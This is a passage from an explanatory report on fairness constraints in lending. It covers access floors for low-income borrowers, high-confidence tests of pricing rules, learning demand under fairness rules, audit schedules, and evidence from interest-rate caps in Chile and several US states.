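Finally, the access rate measured in the test must be at least 54.1%. If true access is exactly 54.1%, the measured rate will be lower about half the time. To pass four times in five, the lender needs a price that brings true access to about 56.2%, which raises its revenue loss to 4.0%.

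### Prices that have to pass a test

The lender can write the test into the software that chooses prices. Seldonian algorithms work this way. Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced the framework in 2019, and the name refers to a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the framework to the answers of language models, sets out its main steps. For an access floor, they would be:

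1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to find the most profitable prices that seem likely to pass.
3. Use the other part to calculate a lower confidence bound on the group's access at those prices.
4. Adopt the prices if the bound is at or above the floor. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

If a set of prices fails the test, the lender can't simply try another on the same data, because each retry gives a bad rule another chance to pass. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) stops after one failure for this reason. A test at 95% confidence passes a rule that just misses the floor about 5% of the time. If the lender tested 20 such rules on separate samples and kept whichever passed, it would end up with a bad one 64% of the time.

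*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) introduces RobinHood, an algorithm that learns from past records which action to take for each kind of customer. The user defines fairness and sets the highest acceptable chance of getting an unfair rule. The paper tests RobinHood on loan approval, among other tasks, but approval is a simpler problem than pricing because it doesn't depend on whether the applicant likes the offer. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) objects that RobinHood is hard to scale to large datasets with many variables and may give up a lot of performance for its guarantee.

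Pricing makes the shortage of data worse. Suppose the lender has 400 low-income applicants in its test data and originally chose their prices at random from five options. Only about 80 of them will have received the price the lender now wants to test, so measured access has to be about 59%.

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses all of the data both to choose rules and to test them. The method adds noise when shortlisting rules, so that no single customer's data has much influence on the shortlist. It then corrects the confidence bounds for the number of rules on the shortlist rather than the number considered. On a company's data about which users to send text messages, it found acceptable rules up to four times as often as the alternatives did. The signals in that data were weak compared with the random variation, as they often are in data on loan take-up.

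When no rule passes, Cho and colleagues fall back on a baseline rule, normally whatever the firm was doing before. That is sensible if the aim is to avoid making things worse, and their guarantees limit how far an outcome may fall below the baseline. But it doesn't help a group whose access was already too low. If the lender in the running example returns to its old price of 4, access returns to 40%. A lender with an access floor should instead choose a fallback price in advance that is low enough to leave little doubt that the floor will be met, such as 2, at which 60% would borrow. This would cost the lender 6.1% of its revenue, giving it a good reason to collect more data.

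*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it produces but can't regulate one that somebody else trained. So a bank that buys its pricing model from a vendor can still test the vendor's prices, but may have no way to fix them if they fail the test.

### Learning demand while obeying the rule

Instead of testing once, a seller can adjust its prices continually as customers respond. Researchers judge such methods by their regret, which is the revenue the seller loses because it didn't know demand at the start. Over T selling periods,

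regret = the sum over all periods of (best expected revenue under the rule - expected revenue at the prices charged).

Without a fairness rule, good methods keep regret growing roughly in proportion to √T, so the average loss per period halves whenever the number of periods quadruples.

*Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) studies Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei's limit on the price gap between two groups, which is a fraction of the gap at the unconstrained prices. The seller doesn't know those prices, so it has to learn the limit as well as demand. The method first searches for each group's unconstrained price while offering both groups the same price. It then tries pairs of prices that differ by slightly less than the estimated limit, and charges the best pair from then on. The price gap stays within the true limit in every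 period with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of periods, T, grows.

Regret under this method grows as T^(4/5), so halving the average loss takes 32 times as many periods instead of four. Revenue is nearly flat around its peak, which makes the peak hard to find. If the search lasts a periods, the price is still off by around a^(-1/4) when it ends. The search costs an amount of revenue proportional to a, and the remaining error costs about T × a^(-1/4) afterwards. The two balance when a = T^(4/5). Chen, Lyu and colleagues proved that, without assuming a formula for demand, no method that reliably obeys the rule can do better in general.

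Obeying a price rule during the search can be terrible for access. In the running example, the lender has to try prices around 10 to find the best one for higher-income applicants. Everyone faces the same price at this stage, so no low-income applicant would borrow while the lender tried those prices.

A fixed limit on the price gap is easier, because the seller knows it from the start. *Dynamic Pricing with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Miao and Wang, 2025) combines such a limit with a second one on how much each group's price may change over time. Chen, Lyu and colleagues report that an earlier version of that paper has regret of about √T, assuming a simple formula for demand.

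Some price rules also make demand harder to learn. *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023) studies a rule that requires similar prices for customers who want the product about equally. When the rule is strict enough, the best prices rise linearly with how much customers want the product. The seller then can't easily tell whether a customer declined because of her traits or her price, and regret grows as T^(2/3).

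Rules about access are harder to obey from the first day, because the seller doesn't know how many people will accept a price until it has tried that price. Chen, Lyu and colleagues conclude that strict access parity is impossible in the first few periods. They instead penalize the seller by γ times the amount by which the access gap exceeds its limit. A penalty could also enforce a floor, but only if γ is at least as large as the floor's shadow price, which is 1 in the running example. If γ were 0.5, the lender would do best to stop at 45% access and accept the penalty.

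Cohen, Miao and Wang handle access parity with a primal-dual method, which adjusts a shadow price as results come in. With an access floor, the imaginary subsidy would rise after access fell short. Xu, Qiao and Wang (2022) report in *Doubly Fair Dynamic Pricing* that the earlier version also had regret of about √T, but limited only the total access gap over all periods.

Xu, Qiao and Wang's method keeps the average price quoted to each group equal throughout, and is designed to equalize the average price buyers in each group pay. The seller controls its quotes but has to learn who will accept them, so the total gap in prices paid grows as √T. Xu, Qiao and Wang proved that any method with the best possible regret must allow a gap of about that size.

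| Rule | Growth of regret | When the rule holds |
|---|---|---|
| Price gap within a fraction of the unconstrained gap | T^(4/5) | Every period, almost certainly |
| Price gap within a fixed amount | √T | Every period |
| Access gap, enforced by a penalty | T^(4/5), including penalties | Not guaranteed in any period |
| Access gap, limited in total | √T | Over the whole run |
| Equal average prices quoted and paid | √T | Quoted: every period. Paid: the average gap shrinks over time |

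These rates describe growth and leave out constants, so a lender can't use them to estimate its first-year losses. A rule that holds only over the whole run also does little to protect someone who applies early, when the lender knows least.

None of these methods enforces an access floor, which may be easier to maintain than parity while the lender is still learning. Access rises as the price falls, so the lender can start well below the price it expects to need and raise it in small steps, stopping before the lower confidence bound on access drops below the floor. Parity has no equally obvious safe starting point, because a low price for one group could open a gap in the other direction.

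### When customers misstate their group

A discount gives people outside the group a reason to claim they belong to it. If low-income borrowers pay 3% interest and others pay 10%, a higher-income borrower who passes as low-income saves $700 a year on a $10,000 loan.

Suppose 20 of every 100 higher-income applicants falsely claim to have low incomes, and the lender believes them and gives them cheaper loans. Its revenue falls from 3.25 to about 3.01 per applicant, a bigger loss than the floor itself caused. The false claims also make access look better. Among 120 people recorded as low-income, 67 borrow, or 56%. A lender that adjusts its price until recorded access is 50% will raise it to 3.64. Applicants who really have low incomes will then pay more, and only 44% of them will borrow.

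Lenders can check income against payslips or tax records, and many already do. But the paperwork can deter the low-income applicants the discount is for. If one in ten of those who would have borrowed gives up because of it, access falls from 50% to 45%.

The lender could also make lying less profitable by narrowing the price gap. If lying takes enough effort and risk that applicants would do it only to save more than 4, prices of 3 and 7 leave nobody with a reason to lie. Revenue is then about 3.03, roughly what the lender would have earned with a fifth of higher-income applicants lying, but the records are accurate. In a 2025 test on mortgage data, a learning method designed to limit price gaps and discourage false claims had 35% lower regret than a benchmark method. That is encouraging for revenue, but regret doesn't measure how many members of the protected group got loans.

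### Monitoring and audit

Monitoring starts with one record for every person who applied or received a quote, whether or not she borrowed. It should include:

- the date, the data used to set her price, and the version of the pricing rule
- the price quoted, and the chance of drawing that price if it was random
- her group, and whether she stated it, proved it or the lender guessed it
- the outcome: refused, declined, abandoned or borrowed
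- any earlier applications, since people may reapply in the hope of a better rate

Suppose the lender in the running example aims for 54.1% and receives 400 low-income applications a month. A reasonable schedule would be:

| How often | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Whether quotes match the approved rule | Correct errors, and refund anyone who was overcharged |
| Monthly | Refusals, take-up at each price and the mix of applicants | Investigate sudden changes, and cut prices at once if access has collapsed |
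| Quarterly | Access among the last 1,200 low-income applicants | Cut the group's price if access is below 52.4% |
| Yearly | The demand model, and group membership in a random sample | Put any new prices through the full test |

The quarterly trigger of 52.4% is the lowest result at which the lender can be 95% confident of meeting the floor. If true access fell to 50%, the check would detect the drop 95% of the time. If true access were still 54.1%, the lender would cut its price needlessly in about one quarter in nine. It would also do so about half the time if it applied the same test to a single month's 400 applicants.

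The size of the cut depends on how strongly the group responds to price. If quarterly access were 50%, 4.1 percentage points below the lender's target, the lender would lower the group's price by 0.41. To keep its estimate of that response up to date, the lender could quote a randomly chosen tenth of the group a price 1 above or below the usual one. At a usual price of 3, this costs about 0.15% of revenue and leaves average access unchanged.

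Price increases need a stricter standard. A lender should raise its price only after the higher price has passed a new test. If it raised its price after every good quarter, it would often be responding to luck and would drift back toward the floor.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues describe regulators as reviewing an algorithm's design, inputs and outputs, but the outputs are only prices. An outside auditor also needs the individual application records and enough access to the software to recalculate a sample of quotes. Before launch, the lender should write down the floor, the definition of an applicant, the test and the fallback price. The auditor should see every rule the lender tested, because a single pass means little if 19 other rules failed.

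A lender can overstate access by changing who counts as an applicant. If 45 of 100 low-income applicants borrow, the lender can report access of 50% by reclassifying ten of those who didn't as having never completed an application. The auditor should therefore compare the application records with the raw logs of the lender's website and branches. A random sample of files is a poor substitute for complete records, because the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 400 files, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,700.

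## What a price constraint cannot control in lending

An access floor that works only through the interest rate does not ensure that applicants get the loans they ask for or benefit from them. A shop will sell bread to anyone who pays the posted price, but a lender that has promised affordable rates can still refuse an applicant, lend her less than she asked for or demand the money back sooner. The cost of the loan also depends on whether she repays, and if she can't, she may end up worse off than if she had never borrowed.

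### Refusals and smaller loans

Suppose the lender in the running example approves 60% of low-income applicants. If the 50% floor applies only to approved applicants, it guarantees access for just 0.6 × 50% = 30% of all low-income applicants. Even at a margin of zero, when 80% of approved applicants would accept, access would be 48%. To reach 50%, the lender would have to approve at least 62.5% of low-income applicants, and at that approval rate it would earn nothing on the loans.

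The lender could also meet a floor of this kind by refusing more people. At a price of 4, 40 of every 100 low-income applicants borrow. If the lender can identify 20 of the 60 who would decline and refuses them before making offers, 40 of the remaining 80 accept. This raises the acceptance rate from 40% to 50%, although the lender hasn't cut its price or made any more loans. Fair-lending law restricts refusals based on protected traits such as sex, but income isn't one of them.

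Counting all applicants solves that problem, but a $200 loan still counts as much as a $2,000 one. A lender that has to lend at a loss to reach its floor therefore has a reason to keep those loans small. At a margin of -1 percentage point, it loses $20 a year on a $2,000 loan but only $2 on a $200 one.

Shortening a loan also makes it harder to afford, because the monthly payment rises. An access floor should therefore specify the loan's size and length, for example by counting only applicants who get most of the amount they asked for and roughly the repayment period they wanted.

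### How lenders respond to interest-rate caps

Interest-rate caps provide the best available evidence of how lenders respond when a rule limits only the price. Between 2013 and 2015, Chile lowered its caps on consumer loans of up to about $8,000 by 17 to 24 percentage points. *Price Regulation in Credit Markets* (Cuesta and Sepúlveda, 2017) compared these loans with larger ones, whose cap rule did not change. Average rates fell by 2.6 points, and the number of loans fell by 19%. Among risky borrowers, rates fell by 3.3 points and the number of loans by 24%. Monthly payments on the loans that banks still made were $3.26 lower on average, but banks made about 151,000 fewer loans a year.

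Banks still made many of these loans, but at lower rates. Before the change, 31% of the affected loans had rates above the final cap, and afterwards many had rates exactly at the cap. This suggests that banks had been charging some customers more than they needed to, which is the usual argument for a cap. Cuesta and Sepúlveda caution that the mix of applicants may also have changed.

The people who lost access were often the ones an access floor would protect. *The impact of interest rate ceilings on households' credit access* (Madeira, 2019) compares Chilean households whose risk would have put their rate just above the cap with those just below it. It estimates that the law shut 9.7% of borrowers out of bank consumer loans, with the largest effects on the youngest, poorest and least educated families.

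Lending in Chile fell partly because risky borrowers stopped applying. Retail Banker International, a trade publication, reported that Banco Santander Chile had closed 30 branches for low-income clients and opened 20 for wealthier ones. An executive blamed the cap, although the economy was also slowing. An access floor measured as a share of applicants would not capture this, because someone whose branch has closed may never apply. Whoever enforces the floor also has to track how many applications the group makes.

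American states have had similar results. Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota capped rates at 36% a year for payday lenders and other non-bank lenders between 2016 and 2022. *The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) compares borrowers in these states with borrowers in states without new caps. Five quarters after the caps, debts among the riskiest tenth of borrowers had fallen by about $2,000 relative to similar borrowers elsewhere, and these borrowers were no less likely to be behind on their payments. A companion post found that lending to somewhat safer borrowers rose, so total borrowing fell only slightly. PaymentsJournal reports that the number of subprime accounts fell by 20%.

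Small loans are the hardest to make profitably under a cap, because much of the cost of making a loan doesn't depend on its size. Suppose processing costs $80. At 36%, a one-year loan of $200 brings in at most $72 of interest, while a loan of $2,000 can bring in $720. Consumer Choice Center's *The Perilous Credit Squeeze*, which argues against caps, cites a study of Illinois in which the number of loans to subprime borrowers fell by 38% and their average size rose by 35%. These figures imply that the total amount lent fell by about 16%, so a regulator who tracked only dollars lent would have seen a decline less than half as large as the decline in the number of loans.

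The United States is now discussing a far lower cap. In January 2026, President Trump called for a 10% limit on credit card rates. The average rate on accounts that paid interest was 22.36% in the third quarter (Higham, 2026, *Credit card cap*). Congress hasn't passed a cap, but Democrats take control in the new year, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has offered to work with Trump on one (Mollman, 2026, *Elizabeth Warren offers to work with Trump on 10% credit card cap*). Trump has since said he would work with Democrats on it (Greene, 2026, *What Trump's Proposed Credit Card Interest Rate Cap Could Mean*).

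Sources disagree about whether card companies would keep lending under a cap on interest rates. Brian Shearer, a former CFPB official now at Vanderbilt University, estimated that a 10% cap would save Americans $100 billion. Axios' *How Trump's credit card pitch could save Americans billions* (2026) adds that lending would probably shrink under that cap, whereas a 15% cap would save $48 billion and lending could hold steady. Vanderbilt Law School's own summary is more optimistic, saying that profits on even the riskiest cardholders are high enough to absorb a substantial cut. ICLE, a think tank, objects that Shearer's calculation assumes lenders won't ration credit or raise fees in response.

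That objection seems right. Shearer's figures concern whether banks could afford to keep lending, but a bank that can still make money on risky customers may make more by moving its funds to safer ones, as lenders in the three states appear to have done. A 15% cap would probably exclude fewer people than a 10% cap, but neither would require anyone to lend. An access floor for all applicants would stop lenders from avoiding the cap by refusing loans, though some lenders would then have to make loans that lose money.

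### How repayment changes the cost of a floor

The running example treats expected losses as a fixed part of the lender's cost. In practice, a lower rate can change who borrows and how well they repay.

Safer borrowers often have better alternatives, so a high rate may drive them away first and leave the lender with riskier customers. Where this adverse selection occurs, a price cut brings safer borrowers back, and an access floor costs less than it seems to. But a lower rate may instead attract people with no money to spare, which makes the floor more expensive. A lower rate can also affect repayment directly by making payments smaller.

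Suppose the lender cuts its low-income price from 4 to 3 to meet a 50% floor. For every 100 low-income applicants, 10 more people borrow, and the lender's loss depends on repayment:

| What happens to expected losses | Cost to the lender per 100 low-income applicants |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 |
| Each new borrower costs 1 less than the existing ones | 0 |
| Each new borrower costs 3 more than the existing ones | 40 |
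| Every borrower costs 0.2 less, because payments are smaller | 0 |

A lender that knew it faced the conditions in the last row would charge 3.50 even without a floor. Lowering its price from 3.50 to 3 would cost it 0.01 per applicant across both groups, compared with 0.05 in the original example.

An experiment can separate the two effects. The lender quotes random interest rates, then unexpectedly lowers the rate for a random half of the people who accept. Differences in default between people who pay the same rate but accepted different quotes are due to selection, while differences between people who accepted the same quote but pay different rates are due to the rate itself.

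The evidence on how interest rates affect repayment is mixed. Repayment improved at lower rates in the South African experiment, but Kallus and Zhou cite another pricing experiment, by Sule Alan and Gyongyi Loranth with a subprime lender, that found no effect on default. In Chile, defaults fell by 18% after the cap, but the borrowers who remained were safer to begin with, so the fall is weak evidence of how a lower rate affects the same person's repayment.

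Cuesta and Sepúlveda found no compelling evidence that people with hidden risks were more likely to apply, once they had accounted for risk scores. A lender with good credit data may therefore not have to worry much about who responds to a lower rate. It should be less confident about people with no credit history, because it has the least data on them, and they are often the people an access floor is meant to reach.

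A floor may also cost the lender less over time. Kallus and Zhou cite a later experiment by Karlan and Zinman in Mexico, which suggested that later profits from clients who keep borrowing can outweigh the short-term losses from lower rates. If so, a lender that judged the floor by its first-year results would overestimate the cost.

### Choosing borrowers by profit

Better predictions also let a lender refuse people more selectively. *Profits and Social Impacts* (Athey, Fava and colleagues, 2026) studies how this could affect access, using experiments in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia. Lenders there had approved applicants near their usual cutoff at random, so the profitability of such loans could be measured without bias from the lenders' own choice of borrowers.

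Athey and colleagues trained software to predict the profit on each loan, then estimated what would have happened if the lender had chosen only the most profitable third of applicants. They compared this with a balanced policy that chose the most profitable third within each fifth of the income distribution. The online library Altiorem gives the results in its summary of *Profits and social impacts*:

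| | Gain in profit margin, unrestricted | Gain in profit margin, balanced by income |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Philippines | 8.6 points | 5.5 points |
| All three countries | 4.8 points | 2.5 points |

In Bosnia, the software couldn't reliably predict which loans would be profitable. Overall, unrestricted targeting shifted loans away from women and from applicants with lower incomes or less education.

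A constraint on prices would not have prevented that shift. Suppose the lender in the running example approves 60% of low-income applicants and charges them 4. At that price, 40% of those approved accept, so access is 60% × 40% = 24%. The lender then buys better software, approves only 45% of the group, and cuts the price to 3 to satisfy a floor measured among approved applicants. Now 50% of those approved accept, but access falls to 45% × 50% = 22.5%, so fewer people in the group have loans despite the lower price.

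The balanced policy works like a set of floors on approvals. It cost the lenders in South Africa and the Philippines about half of the extra profit from targeting, a much larger sacrifice than the 1.5% of revenue that the price floor cost in the running example. But they would still have earned more than without targeting. The policy protected only the mix of incomes, so women could still lose out within each income band. All of these applicants were near the cutoff, so the results may not hold for people whom lenders normally approve or reject without hesitation.

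Software doesn't always work against disadvantaged borrowers. The 2020 study *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* examined a peer-to-peer platform, where individual investors choose which loans to fund. It found that disadvantaged borrowers had a better chance of funding, at the same interest rates, when software selected the loans than when the investors did. This is compatible with the finding above, which compares software with random approval of borderline applicants rather than with investors who may have been poor judges of risk.

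A lender can also apply the imaginary subsidy that lowers prices for a group to its approval decisions. In a credit example from *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020), the lender gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when she defaults, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. If it counts an extra 0.5 for every loan to a protected group, the approval threshold for that group drops to 70%. More members get loans, but 20% to 30% of the newly approved borrowers will default.

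A lender has to build the requirement into its decisions, because asking staff to keep it in mind may achieve little. *Dangers of a Double-Bottom Line* (Karlan, Osman and Zinman, 2018) reports an experiment testing this at two for-profit Philippine banks that wanted to lend more to the poor. The banks added a poverty measure to their loan applications, and randomly chosen loan officers received an explanation of its purpose and a reminder of the bank's social mission. According to the paper's subtitle, the experiment missed both of its targets.

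### Rivals without a floor

Most of the pricing models discussed so far have a single seller. With several lenders, the effect of a floor depends on whether it requires them to lend at a loss.

Suppose two lenders each have 100 low-income applicants, and only the first has a 50% floor. It charges 3, and its rival charges 4. If nobody compares offers, 50 people borrow from the first lender and 40 from the second, so access across the market is 45%. If everybody compares, they all go to the first lender and access rises to 50%. The first lender then earns 300 from the group, instead of the 160 it would have earned from its own 100 applicants at a price of 4. The rival would presumably respond by cutting its own price. If they kept undercutting each other until the margin reached zero, 80% of the group would borrow even without a floor.

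Competition has the opposite effect on a floor of 90%, which requires a margin of -1. Without rivals, the lender loses 90 on every 100 low-income applicants and can cover this from the 500 it earns on every 100 higher-income applicants. If a rival pushes the higher-income margin down to 0.50, those earnings fall to about 49. The rival's low-income customers also switch to the lender under the floor because it is cheaper, which doubles that lender's losses. The lender then has a reason to become hard to find, for example by closing branches. A floor this high therefore has to bind every lender, or all of them have to share the cost.

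Markets where a constraint binds one lender but not its rivals are hard to find. The American state caps come closest, because banks and credit unions were exempt. They could have taken on the customers whom the capped lenders dropped, but the riskiest borrowers' debts still fell, so the exempt lenders can't have replaced all of the lost credit. The comparison is imperfect because a cap discourages lending to risky borrowers, while a floor encourages it, but it suggests that regulators shouldn't count on rivals to replace lost credit.

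Cuesta and Sepúlveda also built a model of competition between Chilean banks. Banks with different costs bid for each borrower, and the lowest-cost bank wins at a rate that would leave the runner-up with no profit. In the revised version of their paper (2021), they estimated that the cap reduced consumer surplus by the equivalent of 2.5% of average income, but would raise welfare in a less competitive market. A cap mostly reduces lenders' margins when they are high, but mostly removes loans when margins are already thin. Caps that varied with the borrower's risk still did damage, but less.

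The same logic probably applies to access floors. A lender with high margins can pay for a floor out of profit, as in the running example, but a lender with thin margins has more reason to look for a way around it.

Competition also makes access harder to measure. If every low-income applicant applies to two identical lenders and half of them borrow, split evenly between the two lenders, each lender records access of 25%. For both to reach 50%, every applicant would have to borrow. A regulator should therefore count people across lenders instead of applications at each one. Cuesta and Sepúlveda similarly treated a borrower's applications to different banks within a short period as a single event.

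### Whether the extra loans help

If a floor succeeds, more people in the protected group will have debts, which may or may not benefit them. To test whether loans help borrowers, Karlan and Zinman twice had lenders approve borderline applicants at random. In South Africa, *Expanding Credit Access* found significant net benefits for borrowers, even though the loans cost about 200% a year. In Manila, *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (2010) found no support for the standard claim that credit to small businesses raises profits, business size and household consumption.

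Trials elsewhere have been closer to the second result. J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials, reviewed seven studies of microcredit (small loans to poor households). Access to these loans neither raised incomes nor did widespread harm. In six of the seven studies, it gave borrowers more control over their finances.

Borrowers' results differ widely from these averages. In 2026 CGAP, an organization that works on financial services for poor people, reviewed 405 studies of credit and called credit a "high-variance tool". The gains went mainly to people who had run a business before, controlled how the money was spent and had a profitable use for it. Very poor people who borrowed repeatedly to cover everyday spending were more likely to be harmed, as were people who faced frequent emergencies and rigid repayment schedules. CGAP also found that many women who had to repay a loan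 but didn't control the money fared poorly.

CGAP's review covers low- and middle-income countries, and many of the loans were for businesses, so it is only a rough guide to American consumer credit. But it does show a weakness in access floors. A lender can meet a floor most cheaply by attracting people who respond strongly to price, and the review gives no evidence that these people gain the most from borrowing. A floor for women could also increase the number of women who owe money that someone else spends.

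Losing access can be harmful too. In a survey of Chilean loan applicants, Cuesta and Sepúlveda found that households that used bank credit to deal with a hardship were less likely to cut their spending or miss bills. This is weak evidence on its own, because households that can get bank credit may already be better off, but it is consistent with the American finding that risky borrowers who lost credit were no less likely to fall behind.

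The best reply to these doubts is that nobody has to take the loan, and an applicant usually knows more about her needs than a lender or regulator does. Most of the benefit of a lower price also goes to people who would have borrowed anyway. In the running example, cutting the price from 4 to 3 saves 1 for each of the 40 existing borrowers, while the 10 new borrowers gain only 0.50 each by their own valuation, or 5 in total. The group would still come out ahead unless the loans left the new borrowers worse off by more than 4 each on average.

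This reply is persuasive when the borrower understands the terms and controls the money, but much weaker when she underestimates how hard repayment will be or her husband decides how to spend the loan. A lender can reduce the first problem with clear terms and repayment schedules that fit the borrower's income, but a price constraint won't reduce it.

The alternative is to set a floor on outcomes instead of loans. Kallus and Zhou treat borrowing as something that may affect a person's later welfare, and suggest that a firm could aim for that welfare directly. Let b be the expected benefit of a loan to a particular applicant. The lender would then choose the price that maximizes

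(p + s × b) × D(p).

If b is 1 for everyone, this is the ordinary access floor. If b varies, people who would gain more from the loan get a larger discount, and people the loan would harm pay more than the unconstrained price.

Suppose a loan is worth 2 to half of the low-income group and nothing to the other half, although both halves have the same demand. Under an access floor of 50%, the lender charges everyone in the group 3, and the average benefit is 0.50. Under a floor of 0.50 on the average benefit, the lender charges the first half 3 and the second half 4. Meeting this floor costs the lender half as much, but access is 45%, and the second half pays more because software has predicted that the loan won't help them.

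Lenders can't yet predict well how much a loan will benefit a borrower. For South Africa and the Philippines, Athey and colleagues estimated that choosing the most profitable borrowers would change the effect of loans on income by 18% and 47%. The standard errors were 31% and 37%, so even the direction of the change is uncertain. A lender that set prices by predicted benefit would be denying people discounts on very weak evidence.

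A more practical option is to keep the access floor and add a limit on harm. CGAP recommends tracking the share of income borrowers spend on debt, how often they renew loans they can't repay, and how their loans grow over time. The lender could also refuse anyone with more than, say, a one-in-four chance of default. In the earlier approval example, it could then lower its threshold for the protected group from 80% to 75%, but not to 70%. If that leaves access below the floor, cutting the price may not raise it enough, and the lender or its regulator has to decide whether the floor or the limit on harm takes priority.
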